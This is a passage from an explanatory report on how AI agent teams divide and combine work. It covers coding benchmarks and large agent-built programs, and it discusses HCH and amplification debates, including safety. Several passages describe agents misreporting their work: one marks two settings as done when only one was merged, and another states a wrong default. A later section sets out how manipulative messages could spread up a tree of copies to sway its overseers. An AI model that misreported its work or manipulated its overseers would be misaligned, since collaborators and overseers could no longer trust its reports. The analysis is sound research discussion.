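This is partly due to how the benchmark merges code. If Git reports a conflict, the script tries keeping both agents' lines, and if that fails, it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With Git's ordinary merge alone, messaging raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%. With the two fallbacks, the rate was 28% whether or not the agents could message each other. The script could therefore have resolved many of the conflicts that the agents avoided by messaging.

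The agents also talked mostly about where to edit and too little about what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to add a setting in the same few lines of `groupby`, a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One had to add a `case_sensitive` setting, off by default, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" go in different groups. The other had to add a setting for listing the groups in reverse order.

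The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words and settled which lines each would edit, but they never agreed on the default for `case_sensitive`. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both settings into its own version and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent didn't correct this, and the task failed. One sentence giving the default value could have prevented the failure.

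The instructions may have contributed. They required agents to prevent merge conflicts and give exact file paths and line numbers, but not to agree on names, default values or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues developed the instructions by adding a rule for each kind of failure they saw, and report that such changes helped only slightly.

In a review of 50 failed attempts by pairs of agents, the main cause in 42% was that one agent carried on as if the other's work didn't exist, even though the other had clearly said what it was doing. In one run, an agent reported the exact lines where it had added functions for registering filters. Its partner then rewrote the surrounding code and predicted that the two versions would merge cleanly. They merged without conflict, but the merged program no longer contained the new functions.

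In another 32% of the failures, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and later marked both as done, but the merged code contained only the first. Its partner couldn't check because the agents can't open each other's copies of the code. If the first agent had pasted the finished line of code into a message, its partner would have had something to check.

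The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as vague messages and unanswered questions. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred but got no reply, and both agents continued on their own assumptions.

### Results with newer models

The benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), reported results for GPT-5.5 in May. This time, pairs could share code through Git as well as send messages. In a third arrangement, one agent was the lead, responsible for combining both features into one working version.

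| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead agent and a second agent | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and two equal agents was only five percentage points, compared with about 20 for GPT-5. Some of the improvement may come from sharing code, since the original test allowed only messages. Splitting the work saved very little time, and probably even less than measured, because the single agents ran on busier machines.

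The equal pairs' successes rarely came from merging two separate pieces of work. Only 13% of the pairs produced changes that merged cleanly. In 56% the changes conflicted, and the script used only the first agent's version. In the other 32%, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench describes this last group as agents copying each other until one feature is lost, but that can't be true of all of them. Since 51% of the pairs passed, at least three-quarters of the successes must have come from a single version in which one agent had already combined both features before the merge.

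In teams with a lead, the lead was responsible for combining the features. It typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished, adding the partner's feature to its own and rerunning the tests. In 87% of these teams' failures, the submitted code couldn't be applied or loaded, so no test could run to show whether the individual features worked.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as unfair because the tests require something that the descriptions don't mention or leave open. For example, one description asks for JSON and CSV files, but the tests also require YAML. Another calls a setting `compress`, while the tests call it `compression`. GPT-5.5 solved 66% of the remaining tasks alone, 59% as an equal pair and 74% with a lead. The unfair tasks lower everyone's score, probably including the January figures, but they don't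 explain why equal pairs do worse than a single agent.

Du and colleagues had a stake in the audit because they were testing their own system on the same benchmark. In that system, agents propose working rules after repeated problems, such as reviewing any interface change before merging it, and software enforces the rules they adopt. Pairs of agents using the system solved 79% of the tasks that remained after exclusions. But they used Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison with GPT-5.5 teams can't separate the effect of the system from that of the model. Most of the excluded tasks were also ones the system had failed. On all 616 tasks with a verdict, it scored 63.0%, about the same as the GPT-5.5 teams with a lead (63.5%).

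Their smaller comparison, which used only Opus 4.6, is more informative. A single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, two equal agents solved 13, and two agents using the new system solved 28. Splitting the work between equal agents halved Opus 4.6's success rate but reduced GPT-5.5's much less. The new system removed the loss by enforcing review and requiring joint approval of the final version, but it barely improved on one agent working alone.

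### Twelve hours on a game

Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tracked what fraction of their pull requests the agents merged into the main version, and how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Du and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a team of agents accepted 168 sets of changes but merged only two pull requests.

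Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because the typical agent worked almost entirely in files it had written itself. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked extensively on shared files. A high merge rate doesn't show that the parts work together, since separate files can merge cleanly and still clash, as with the stale price.

The finished games were all bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Neither assigning roles to teams in advance nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games. A single agent with the same taste might have made an equally bad game, so the quality of the games is weak evidence about how well agents combine their work. But better merging didn't lead to a good product when no test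 could show the agents whether the game was worth playing.

### Looking for security flaws

Some tasks need very little combining. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was real and new. The result is a list, so if one agent misses a flaw, the other findings remain correct.

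A group of agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about a third as many per token. But the independent agents were told to search the main directories, and roughly half of the group's findings were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage therefore came mainly from its freedom to choose where to search, although its agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

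Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they shared only 12 findings, but those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found. The choice of model made a large difference here too, as a group running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Large programs built by agents

Agents have also produced large programs whose parts depend on each other. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude moved it in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, singles out the project's trial runs and its adversarial review, in which the reviewer's job is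 to find faults.

Rewriting an existing program avoids much of the integration problem. The old version divides the work into parts with settled interfaces and shows what each part should do. Two agents translating different files can both consult the original, so they are less likely to make conflicting choices. Bun also had an extensive set of tests written in JavaScript and TypeScript, which can check its behaviour whatever language Bun is written in. The agents building the fantasy game had no existing version to consult and no such tests.

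In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine code. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 to produce and can build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. While the agents were working through existing compiler tests, each could choose a different failure to fix. But building Linux was a single test, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

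Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took further tests on combinations.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had written more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week. The number of lines is weak evidence of how well the parts fit together. In an earlier design, agents with equal roles claimed tasks through a shared file, but they held on to their claims for too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then had some agents plan tasks and others carry them out. It also tried a separate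 agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but this slowed the work down, and the agents writing the code could resolve conflicts themselves.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Much of the difference comes from how much the parts depend on each other. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could divide closely linked tasks into independent ones before starting. When no two agents could edit the same file, all the work went to a single agent, because the paired features always shared files. When agents could edit different regions of the same file, 12 of 14 merges conflicted. A clean division requires knowing which lines will change, which becomes clear only after someone has written the code.

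In seven of 28 tasks, dividing and merging the work broke a feature that a single agent had got right. No such losses occurred when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. The samples are small, with only one run per task, and another apparent improvement in the same series fell from 60% on ten tasks to 40% on twenty.

The Decoder reports that an earlier round of the experiments by Kim and colleagues showed the same pattern across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams ranged from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent, and the tasks that benefited were those whose parts could run in parallel.

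An automatic check helps when it covers the connection that is likely to break. In one of the GPT-5.5 experiments, the first agent left a short test program for its feature, and the second agent had to keep that test passing. The number of solved tasks rose from five to eight out of 14. All three gains came on tasks where the second agent had previously broken the first one's feature. On 14 other tasks without such breakages, the number solved fell from nine to eight.

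Ordinary tests can miss these connections. In *AsynCodeBench*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote separate checks for 52 dependencies between parts in 19 programming tasks, such as whether one agent's code correctly uses a function another agent wrote. They tested ten models in teams with a manager that could read the code but not change it. On average, the merged programs earned 48% of the points on the ordinary tests but satisfied only 19% of the dependencies. In 32 of 190 runs, the program passed at least 80% of its tests but satisfied fewer than half of its dependencies.

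Single agents also left many dependencies unsatisfied, so not all of these failures come from dividing the work. The table compares three generations of Qwen models of the same size. In this comparison, the manager could also repair the merged code.

| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Dependencies satisfied, one agent | Dependencies satisfied, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42% | 12% | 32% |
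| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 37% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 77% | 65% |

The two older models connected the parts better as a team than alone, but the newest model did better alone. Between the last two generations, the single agent improved by 40 percentage points and the team by less than two. Newer models therefore aren't necessarily better at combining parallel work, even though Anthropic's later models merged far more of their changes than its earlier ones.

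There is also less reason to divide small tasks when the models are better. Four of the ten models scored lower on the ordinary tests in their best team arrangement than alone, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4, which both reached 94% alone. A single agent could finish most of these tasks, but it could hardly have translated half a million lines of Bun in 11 days.

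## Can the combining step itself be split into small tasks?

If a combining step is too hard for one copy, that copy could split it like any other task. Suppose a copy has to merge two sorted lists of a million numbers each, far more than it can read. It holds a pointer to each list and opens only the first number in each. It takes the smaller number, has another copy merge the rest, and returns the number followed by a pointer to the reply. Every later copy does the same. The merged list is complete and in order, although no copy reads more than two numbers.

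Defenders of recursive task decomposition hope that most combining can work like this. Critics think that some of it requires one mind to understand many parts at once. The two sides often talk past each other because they are discussing different claims:

- **Existence:** there is a tree that solves the task using only steps a single copy can do.
- **Discovery:** the copies can find that tree when none of them knows the answer beforehand.
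- **Cost:** somebody can afford to run the tree, or to train a model that gives the same answers.

### Does a suitable tree exist?

In a May 2018 talk, Ought explained why its framework can run any algorithm. The copies can act as an interpreter, a program that executes other programs. An interpreter applies a short list of rules, such as "to evaluate a sum, evaluate both parts and add the results", and a copy can apply one rule in a few minutes. So if some program can solve a problem, a tree of short tasks can run it. Ought concluded that when the framework fails, it must be because the copies couldn't come up with the right program through short tasks.

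Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved a more exact result for language models with limited context. In their setup, a parent receives only a copy's answer and never its reasoning. Let n be the length of the problem, and let S(n), which must be at least n, set the size of each copy's context. Then

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that these recursive models can solve with each context limited to a constant multiple of S(n) tokens. The infinity signs mean that the depth of the tree and the total number of tokens are unlimited. A model that writes all its reasoning into one context of this size can solve only problems that take roughly S(n)² steps.

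In the proof, the copies answer small questions about a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. For example, a copy might be asked what cell 5 contains after step 1,000.

1. It asks where on the tape the machine was after step 999.
2. If the machine was at another cell, step 1,000 did not change cell 5. The copy asks what cell 5 contained after step 999 and returns that.
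3. If the machine was at cell 5, the copy asks which internal state it was in and which symbol it was reading. It then looks up in the machine's table of rules what the machine wrote.

Copies answer questions about the machine's state and position the same way, and at step 0 they read the original input. Each copy needs only that input, a step number, a cell number and a few symbols, so no copy sees the whole tape. Combining their answers takes at most simple arithmetic and looking up a rule. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) had used nearly the same construction for a version of HCH without pointers.

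The theorem assumes that every copy can hold the whole input, so it doesn't cover a book longer than the context. The tree may also have to be exponentially deep. Yang and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of levels, recursion is no more powerful than a single model that regularly summarises its notes and deletes the originals. This weaker result applies to coding tools that stop delegating after a few levels.

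The total work can be enormous too. In the construction above, the number of calls more than doubles with every step of the machine, so working out its state after 100 steps takes over 10³⁰ calls. These calls contain only about 20,000 different questions, so storing and reusing answers would avoid most of the calls, but the basic model has no shared store.

Most importantly, the machine's rules are already built into the model, and every copy applies them without error. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a way to split the combining step exists, but not that it can be found.

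The same is true of the experiments in the paper. In one, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for one variable, calling a copy of itself to solve the rest, and trying the opposite value if that failed. It answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which had more conditions than any puzzle in its training. Guessing would score 50%. In another, small models learned to reproduce searches through positions on a 4×4 Go board. The recursive model got every step right in 38.5% of searches longer than those in its training, compared with 1% for a model that kept the whole search in one context. At each step, the models were given the correct earlier steps, so mistakes could not build up.

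In both experiments, a conventional program had produced the example splits. Combining was also simple, since a puzzle has a solution if either value of the variable leads to one.

### Can the copies find it?

Ought answered that the copies can also use the tree to work out how to split a task. A copy first asks, "What approach should we take to problem #1?" It receives a pointer, #2, to the reply, and then asks for the result of applying approach #2 to problem #1. With a larger budget for the first question, the copies might choose a completely different approach. They can also ask how best to look for approaches, and so on.

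Whether this works is a different question from whether a good tree exists. The difference shows most clearly in a comparison of HCH with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In an idealised debate, the first system gives an answer and an explanation, which is a list of statements that together imply the answer, including the claim that the other statements imply it. The second system picks a statement to dispute, and the first either explains that statement in the same way or asks the judge to check it. The first system wins if the judge can confirm the final statement.

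Let D₀ be the set of statements that the judge can verify directly. D₁ adds every statement with an explanation made up entirely of statements in D₀, D₂ does the same with D₁, and so on. An honest first system can win with any answer that belongs to one of these sets, because ideal debaters can search through all possible explanations. But the copies in HCH don't start with the answer, so they have to think of the right subquestions themselves. If something told every copy the best way to split its question, HCH could do roughly what ideal debate can.

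Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check it. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, which is a new prime. A judge can check every step with school arithmetic. But a copy that has never seen the proof has to think of asking how to make a new prime from a finite list, which is most of the difficulty in finding the proof.

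People usually reach such questions by going back and forth, because each answer suggests a better question. If each answer increases a person's understanding of a problem by a fraction c, then t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t. A copy that gets excellent answers to 50 subquestions, each adding 10%, increases its understanding about 117-fold. Someone who works alone for years and gains only 0.01% from each of 100,000 small questions increases theirs about 22,000-fold.

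These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on whether a copy can write down what it has understood. If it can, another copy can continue from there, and the limit of 50 questions doesn't matter. If much of the understanding is lost, each copy starts again near the beginning. Asking a copy for the best next question doesn't avoid the problem, because the request has to convey everything learned so far.

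### Concepts that take weeks to learn

Ought said that exercises from the middle of a mathematics textbook seemed especially hard for this reason. Someone who reaches one has usually solved many simpler exercises and built up the concepts and habits needed to solve it. A tree of people with 15 minutes each has to replace that background with something written down. Ought wasn't sure how to do this, but tentatively suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into large structures of pointers that represent what each statement means, so that copies could ask whether one statement implies another.

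In another of Ought's examples, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, when none of the participants knows the language. The copies might work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases in it. Ought expected finding the right way to split this task to be substantially harder than doing the task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a similar objection in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined copies that live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of such copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor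 for it is good enough for someone without calculus to use in an engineering design.

Yudkowsky also doubted that more rounds of amplification would help. If a Go-playing network improves a little with more time to think and then levels off, training a new network to predict the moves it settles on cannot raise play past that level, unless something outside the system, such as the result of the game, shows which moves are better. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Christiano proposed finding simple tasks on which the two disagreed and running the experiment.

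Defenders also answer the calculus example. They argue that anything people can state formally can be divided among many copies, and that intuition mainly helps people reach the same conclusions faster. If a solution came from a flash of insight, the tree could generate many candidate ideas and test each one. Testing an idea is often easier than having it, but the copies must be able to split the testing too. A skill that exists only as trained intuition is harder to replace, because the copies can't get it by asking questions and would have to learn it again from data.

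Both examples are less convincing for today's language models. These models learned calculus in training, and some can read a whole textbook at once, so a tree of them doesn't have to rebuild this knowledge in 15-minute pieces. It is still unclear whether the copies could develop concepts that weren't in their training data and pass them on while they work.

### Running a program that nobody understands

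The universality argument also creates a problem for safety. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written rules for arranging Chinese characters. The person produces replies without understanding them, yet they make sense to Chinese speakers outside. Yudkowsky used the term "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had described to him, in which people live for one day and pass messages to each other without knowing the overall picture.

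Yudkowsky applied Searle's argument about understanding to good intentions. The person in the room cannot use the Chinese conversation to order a meal they would like. Kind and honest people who carry out a program's steps likewise cannot make the program kind or honest if they don't know what it is doing. The copies in the proof above ask what cell 5 contained after step 999, and their work looks the same whether the machine is designing a bridge or planning a cyberattack.

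The universality argument is therefore less useful to defenders than it first appears. It shows that a tree can be as capable as any program, but in the general case the copies carry out parts of a computation whose purpose they can't see. People could endorse every step, as Ought hoped, but endorsing a table look-up is very little evidence about the consequences of the answer.

Christiano replied in the MIRI exchange that a system becomes harmful when some process within it optimises for the wrong thing, not by chance. The plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, and to combine them in ways that add capability without introducing one. The case for safety had never been that good parts make a good whole. Christiano accepted that well-meaning copies could still carry out harmful optimisation between them, and thought the disagreement was about how far people can split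 up thinking. This makes discovery harder, because the copies need to find a tree that gives the right answer through steps they can understand well enough to judge.

### Is a tree of copies like a company?

Companies have strong financial reasons to divide mental work well, but they often do it badly. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would probably write a better contract than the two of them together. Teams that design complex equipment need people with overlapping knowledge, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. Critics see HCH as an enormous bureaucracy with very short shifts, and expect it to have the same problems, but worse.

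Teams achieve things that individuals can't, but a team of 100 can let its best member do the hardest part alone, whereas a task tree has to succeed with nobody doing more than a small piece. To oversee AI, a task tree also has to work on nearly every task that comes up. Assembly lines show only that some work divides well, which neither side disputes.

Defenders reply that copies differ from employees. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency in firms to conflicts of interest, such as employees who hide information or exaggerate their contribution. Copies of one person share the same values, so they have no such motive. Their labour is also free in an idealised tree, so 99% of it could go into checking, explaining and improving procedures. A good procedure has to be worked out only once, because every copy can use it.

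Shared values remove the motive for claiming undeserved credit, but they don't make it easy to see who deserves it. Suppose hundreds of copies work on a comparison of transit designs that turns out to be wrong. Improving the tree requires finding the cause, but the copy that made the faulty assumption may not know it was at fault. Budgeting is hard for a similar reason. A copy deciding how much to spend on a ridership forecast needs to know how much the forecast could change the final verdict, which depends on work elsewhere in the tree. In a market, prices convey this kind of information, so they are useful even among people who want the same thing.

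Defenders can answer that finding out such things is only more work, and the tree has unlimited labour. But the copies would have to split that work into small tasks too, and whether they can is the original question.

Experience with AI agents gives some evidence. The paired coding agents described earlier ran the same model and had nothing to gain from claiming credit, so a common goal was not enough to make them work well together. The lead agents that helped GPT-5.5 did the combining themselves, so their success doesn't show that this step can be split. Ought's relay with ten-minute turns did little to settle the dispute, because both sides had expected it to go badly.

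### Which messages reach the root?

In a very large tree, persuasive messages might also spread further than true ones. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply, "Whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know this", followed by an argument. If the argument convinces the parent, the parent passes it on. Each copy may be doing its best, but copies are most likely to pass on the messages they find hardest to dismiss, whether or not those messages are true.

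A simple model shows how much depends on the copies' resistance. Suppose that every copy consults ten others, and that one copy in a million writes a message of this kind. A message from 20 levels below the root affects the final answer only if all 20 copies above it accept it. If each does so with probability p, the expected number of messages from that level that affect the answer is

10⁻⁶ × (10p)²⁰

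For p = 5% this is about one in a trillion, and for p = 20% it is about one. Unless the copies reject more than nine in ten of these messages, the number that get through grows with the depth of the tree.

In the model, each decision is independent, but a message that persuades one copy will probably persuade the next identical copy. The tree then works like a search for arguments that the copied person or model is vulnerable to, and a bigger tree searches more thoroughly. Yudkowsky raised a related worry in the MIRI exchange. If the copies' combined work amounts to a powerful search for whatever they approve of, he expects the result to manipulate them.

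One defence is to restrict what copies can send each other. A number or a "yes" leaves little room for persuasion, and Ought listed protection against some security weaknesses as an advantage of short messages. But short messages also make it harder to pass on a fact nobody asked for, such as the river under the bridge. Other copies could specialise in spotting manipulation, or the tree could run experiments to test important claims. The probabilities in the model are made up, so the argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

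### What would it cost?

Ought was willing to use trees far too large to run. To work out a probability, for instance, its copies could list every possible combination of outcomes, delete those that contradict the evidence and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Every step is correct, but the list soon becomes impossibly long. Ought accepted this because distillation would replace the tree with a trained model. If each round of amplification adds one level and doubles the number of copies, 100 rounds would imitate a tree of about 10³⁰ copies, with only a few running at once.

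The model has to replace entire subtrees and learn to do so from a manageable number of examples. Automating single steps would not be enough, because if a model took over 90% of the steps in a tree of that size, people would still have to do 10²⁹ of them.

Distillation can work only if there is a way to get the same answers with less computation. The copies can easily find a tree that breaks an encrypted message by trying every 128-bit key. They split the keys into those that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1, then split each half again. But the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, and a good cipher gives a model no pattern from which to learn to guess the key. Ought acknowledged that some domains would almost certainly resist efficient distillation.

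Trying every possible subquestion runs into the same limit. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, so even 10³⁰ copies would need a good idea of which sequences to try.

In the MIRI exchange, Christiano agreed that a method would be unacceptable if it made the finished AI system a million times slower, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. Distillation therefore has to remove nearly all of the slowdown that the tree causes. Christiano and colleagues' results on algorithmic puzzles are evidence that it sometimes can, at least when a task has an efficient solution.

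A reader of Ought's talk objected that the plan seems circular. If the model learns only from the original questions and the final answers, a few experts could produce the same training data by thinking in the ordinary way, at much lower cost. The objection seems right for questions that experts can answer. The tree becomes useful for training when a question is too hard for any group of experts, but then nobody has a trusted answer to check the tree's answer against.

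## Which ways of organising the work help the parts fit?

Much of the difficulty of combining results comes from how the work was divided. Developers have tried four ways to make the parts fit better: defining the interfaces before work starts, putting dependent subtasks in order, keeping material in shared storage, and having one agent do all the writing while the others only gather information.

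### Fix the interfaces first

The classic advice on interfaces comes from the software engineer David Parnas. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he argued that programmers should list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hide each one inside its own module, instead of dividing a program by the steps it performs.

Parnas's example is a program that makes an index of titles. It reads the titles, makes a version of each one starting with each of its words, sorts the versions and prints them. The obvious split gives each step its own module, but then every module depends on how the program stores the titles in memory, and changing the storage means rewriting all of them. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the titles and the others call its functions, for example to get the third letter of the second word in the tenth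 title. A programmer can then change the storage without changing any other module.

This rule could have prevented the stale price described earlier. If one module held the prices and all other code had to read and change them through its functions, worker B could not have written straight to the database, and A's cache would have stayed inside the module. Whoever divided the work would only have needed to guess that the way of storing prices might change, without foreseeing the cache.

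Chacón Sartori's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a detailed interface helps. When two agents each wrote half of a class, full documentation more than doubled the share of tests their code passed, though a single agent still did much better. The split broke Parnas's rule, because both halves depended on the same choice between a list and a dictionary. Under the rule, one agent would write every function that uses the stored data, which here means the whole class.

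Fixing interfaces in advance takes design time before anyone else can start, and Parnas warned that frequent calls between modules can slow a program down. The rule also protects only against changes behind an interface. If the interface changes, every part that uses it may break. Developers often have to build something before they know which interface they need. Similarly, the GPT-5.5 agents in the CooperBench project could not tell in advance which lines they would change.

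### Do dependent subtasks in order

A part that depends on another part's result can wait for it. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) had a model label each subtask and use the labels to mark where one needs another's result. Their example task is to replace each word in the list "Lucy, Abdou, Olivier" with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items.

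1. The model splits the task into P-1, which replaces the words with numbers, and P-2, "Reverse the list: {P-1}".
2. P-2 has to wait. P-1 splits further into three questions about word lengths, which can run in parallel, and a fourth subtask that adds one to each answer.
3. The lengths are 4, 5 and 7, so P-1 returns 5, 6, 8.
4. A scheduling program puts this list in place of the label in P-2, which returns 8, 6, 5.
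5. The copy at the root takes the first two items and answers 8, 6.

If the model writes a label incorrectly, P-2 may arrive as "Reverse the list:" with nothing after the colon. The copy that combines the results sees the original task, the subtasks and their answers, and its instructions allow it to correct mistakes. In the cases the researchers observed, it ignored the faulty answers and solved the whole task itself. This safeguard is useful when the task involves only three words, but it fails when the task is too large for one copy, which is usually why the task was split.

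Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when splitting can help at all. Let d be the probability of splitting the task correctly, m the probability of combining the answers correctly, and p₁ to p_w the probabilities that the w subtasks succeed. Without error recovery, the probability that the whole tree succeeds is

P(success) = d · m · p₁ · … · p_w

No probability exceeds 1, so the tree can beat a direct attempt only if d · m is higher than the direct success rate and each subtask is more likely to succeed than the original task. Meeting both conditions is not sufficient. Suppose a direct attempt succeeds 60% of the time, splitting 95% and combining 90%. If each subtask succeeds 90% of the time, the tree succeeds about 62% of the time with three subtasks, but only about 56% with four.

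In tests with Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, direct reasoning was better on short lists and the tree was better on long ones. When the task was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the list, the tree became better somewhere between five and seven words. The direct method was allowed a similar amount of computation, which it used to make several attempts and vote on the answer. Newer models can handle much longer lists directly, so the crossover has probably moved to longer lists.

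Results from a newer system, *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggest that ordering by itself may add little. Its agent splits office and shopping tasks into ordered subtasks that pass each other references to stored values. If a subtask fails, control returns to its parent, which can revise the rest of the plan. TaReD completed 69.3% of a set of difficult tasks, compared with 51.3% for an agent that worked through each task in a single chain. But TaReD also had a better way of finding the right tools among 457. When both agents had the same preselected list of tools, both completed 51.3%. TaReD was then only somewhat more consistent, completing every variant of a task in 32% of cases, compared with 26% for the single-chain agent.

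### Planning compared with warnings

Agents that write software at the same time can also follow a schedule. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a small planning program that takes a list of jobs, each with the files it will change and the interfaces it uses. The program gives each file an owner and steers other jobs away from that file. A job that changes an interface merges before the jobs that use it. Jobs with no files in common can run in parallel.

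Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with no coordination and with a system that warns agents when it detects overlapping edits. In nine scripted scenarios, the merged program worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. Warnings were enough when the jobs ran one after another, but when jobs ran simultaneously they came after the conflicting edits. The scripted agents always followed the plan, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the scheduling rules work as intended.

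The tests with real agents are more informative. One agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. Their changes merged without conflicts, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. With the planner, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all five, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. None of the models succeeded in any run with warnings or with no coordination.

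These results don't show that the timing mattered, because the plan gave the field's new name and unit, while the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku acknowledges this and proposes testing a detailed but late warning. The extra detail may account for much of the planner's success, since in the STALE experiments a precise message about a finished change prevented most failures without any schedule.

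Muku also listed the affected files and interfaces by hand. In five runs, no agent edited a file it had been told to leave alone, but an accurate plan requires knowing what each job will affect. Ordering also fails when two parts depend on each other. If the design of a laser should depend on its software and the software on the laser, neither can come first. The planner ignores one of the dependencies in such a loop, and then no longer guarantees that the parts will fit.

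### Keep the material in shared storage

When copies of a model share everything through messages, each copy has to shorten what it passes on. The third remedy is to store the material once and pass pointers to it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) does this with a Python session. The system saves the user's text as a variable and shows the model only the text's length, its opening words and how to access it. The model writes code that opens parts of the text, sends them to other copies and saves the replies in new variables. When the code assigns a value to `Final`, the system returns that value, which can be longer than anything the model could write in a single output.

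The requests to other copies are part of the code, so a loop of a few lines can send thousands of them. A lead agent that has to write out each request can send far fewer.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* extends this design by giving every copy its own tools and files. The paper's example is a document of 536,000 tokens with 1,772 entries. Suppose the entries are messages, and the question is whether spam or ordinary messages are more common. A run would go like this:

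1. The parent looks at the document's structure and sees that there are too many entries to delegate one at a time.
2. It writes a script that creates a subagent for each entry, or for each group of entries, and runs them in parallel.
3. Each subagent reads its messages, judges them and writes a record to a shared file, such as entry 412, "spam".
4. When the last subagent has finished, the script reads the file and combines the records.
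5. The parent sees only what the script prints, and answers the question from that.

The combining code could be as short as this:

```python
records = [json.loads(line) for line in open("labels.jsonl")]
assert sorted(r["entry"] for r in records) == list(range(1772))
counts = Counter(r["label"] for r in records)
print(counts.most_common(1))
```

The second line stops the program if any entry is missing or appears twice. The third counts the labels, and the fourth prints the most common one. No copy has to read 1,772 records, and the count itself is exact.

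Combining results in code avoids the problem with the nine numbers and their medians, because a program can hold every record and compute an exact median. It could also compare all 1.57 million pairs of entries in this document, but it cannot check whether a label is right. If the subagents misjudge 1% of the messages, about 18 labels are wrong. Errors on that scale rarely change which label is more common, but they usually change a count. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* shows this pattern, with scores of about 87% on questions answered with a label and 69% on questions answered with a number, even though near misses earned partial credit.

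The system scored 81.4% overall with GPT-5, compared with 71.8% for a coding agent using the same model without subagents. The paper did not measure the cost, but predicts that most of it will come from subagents rereading shared material.

### Does more recursion help?

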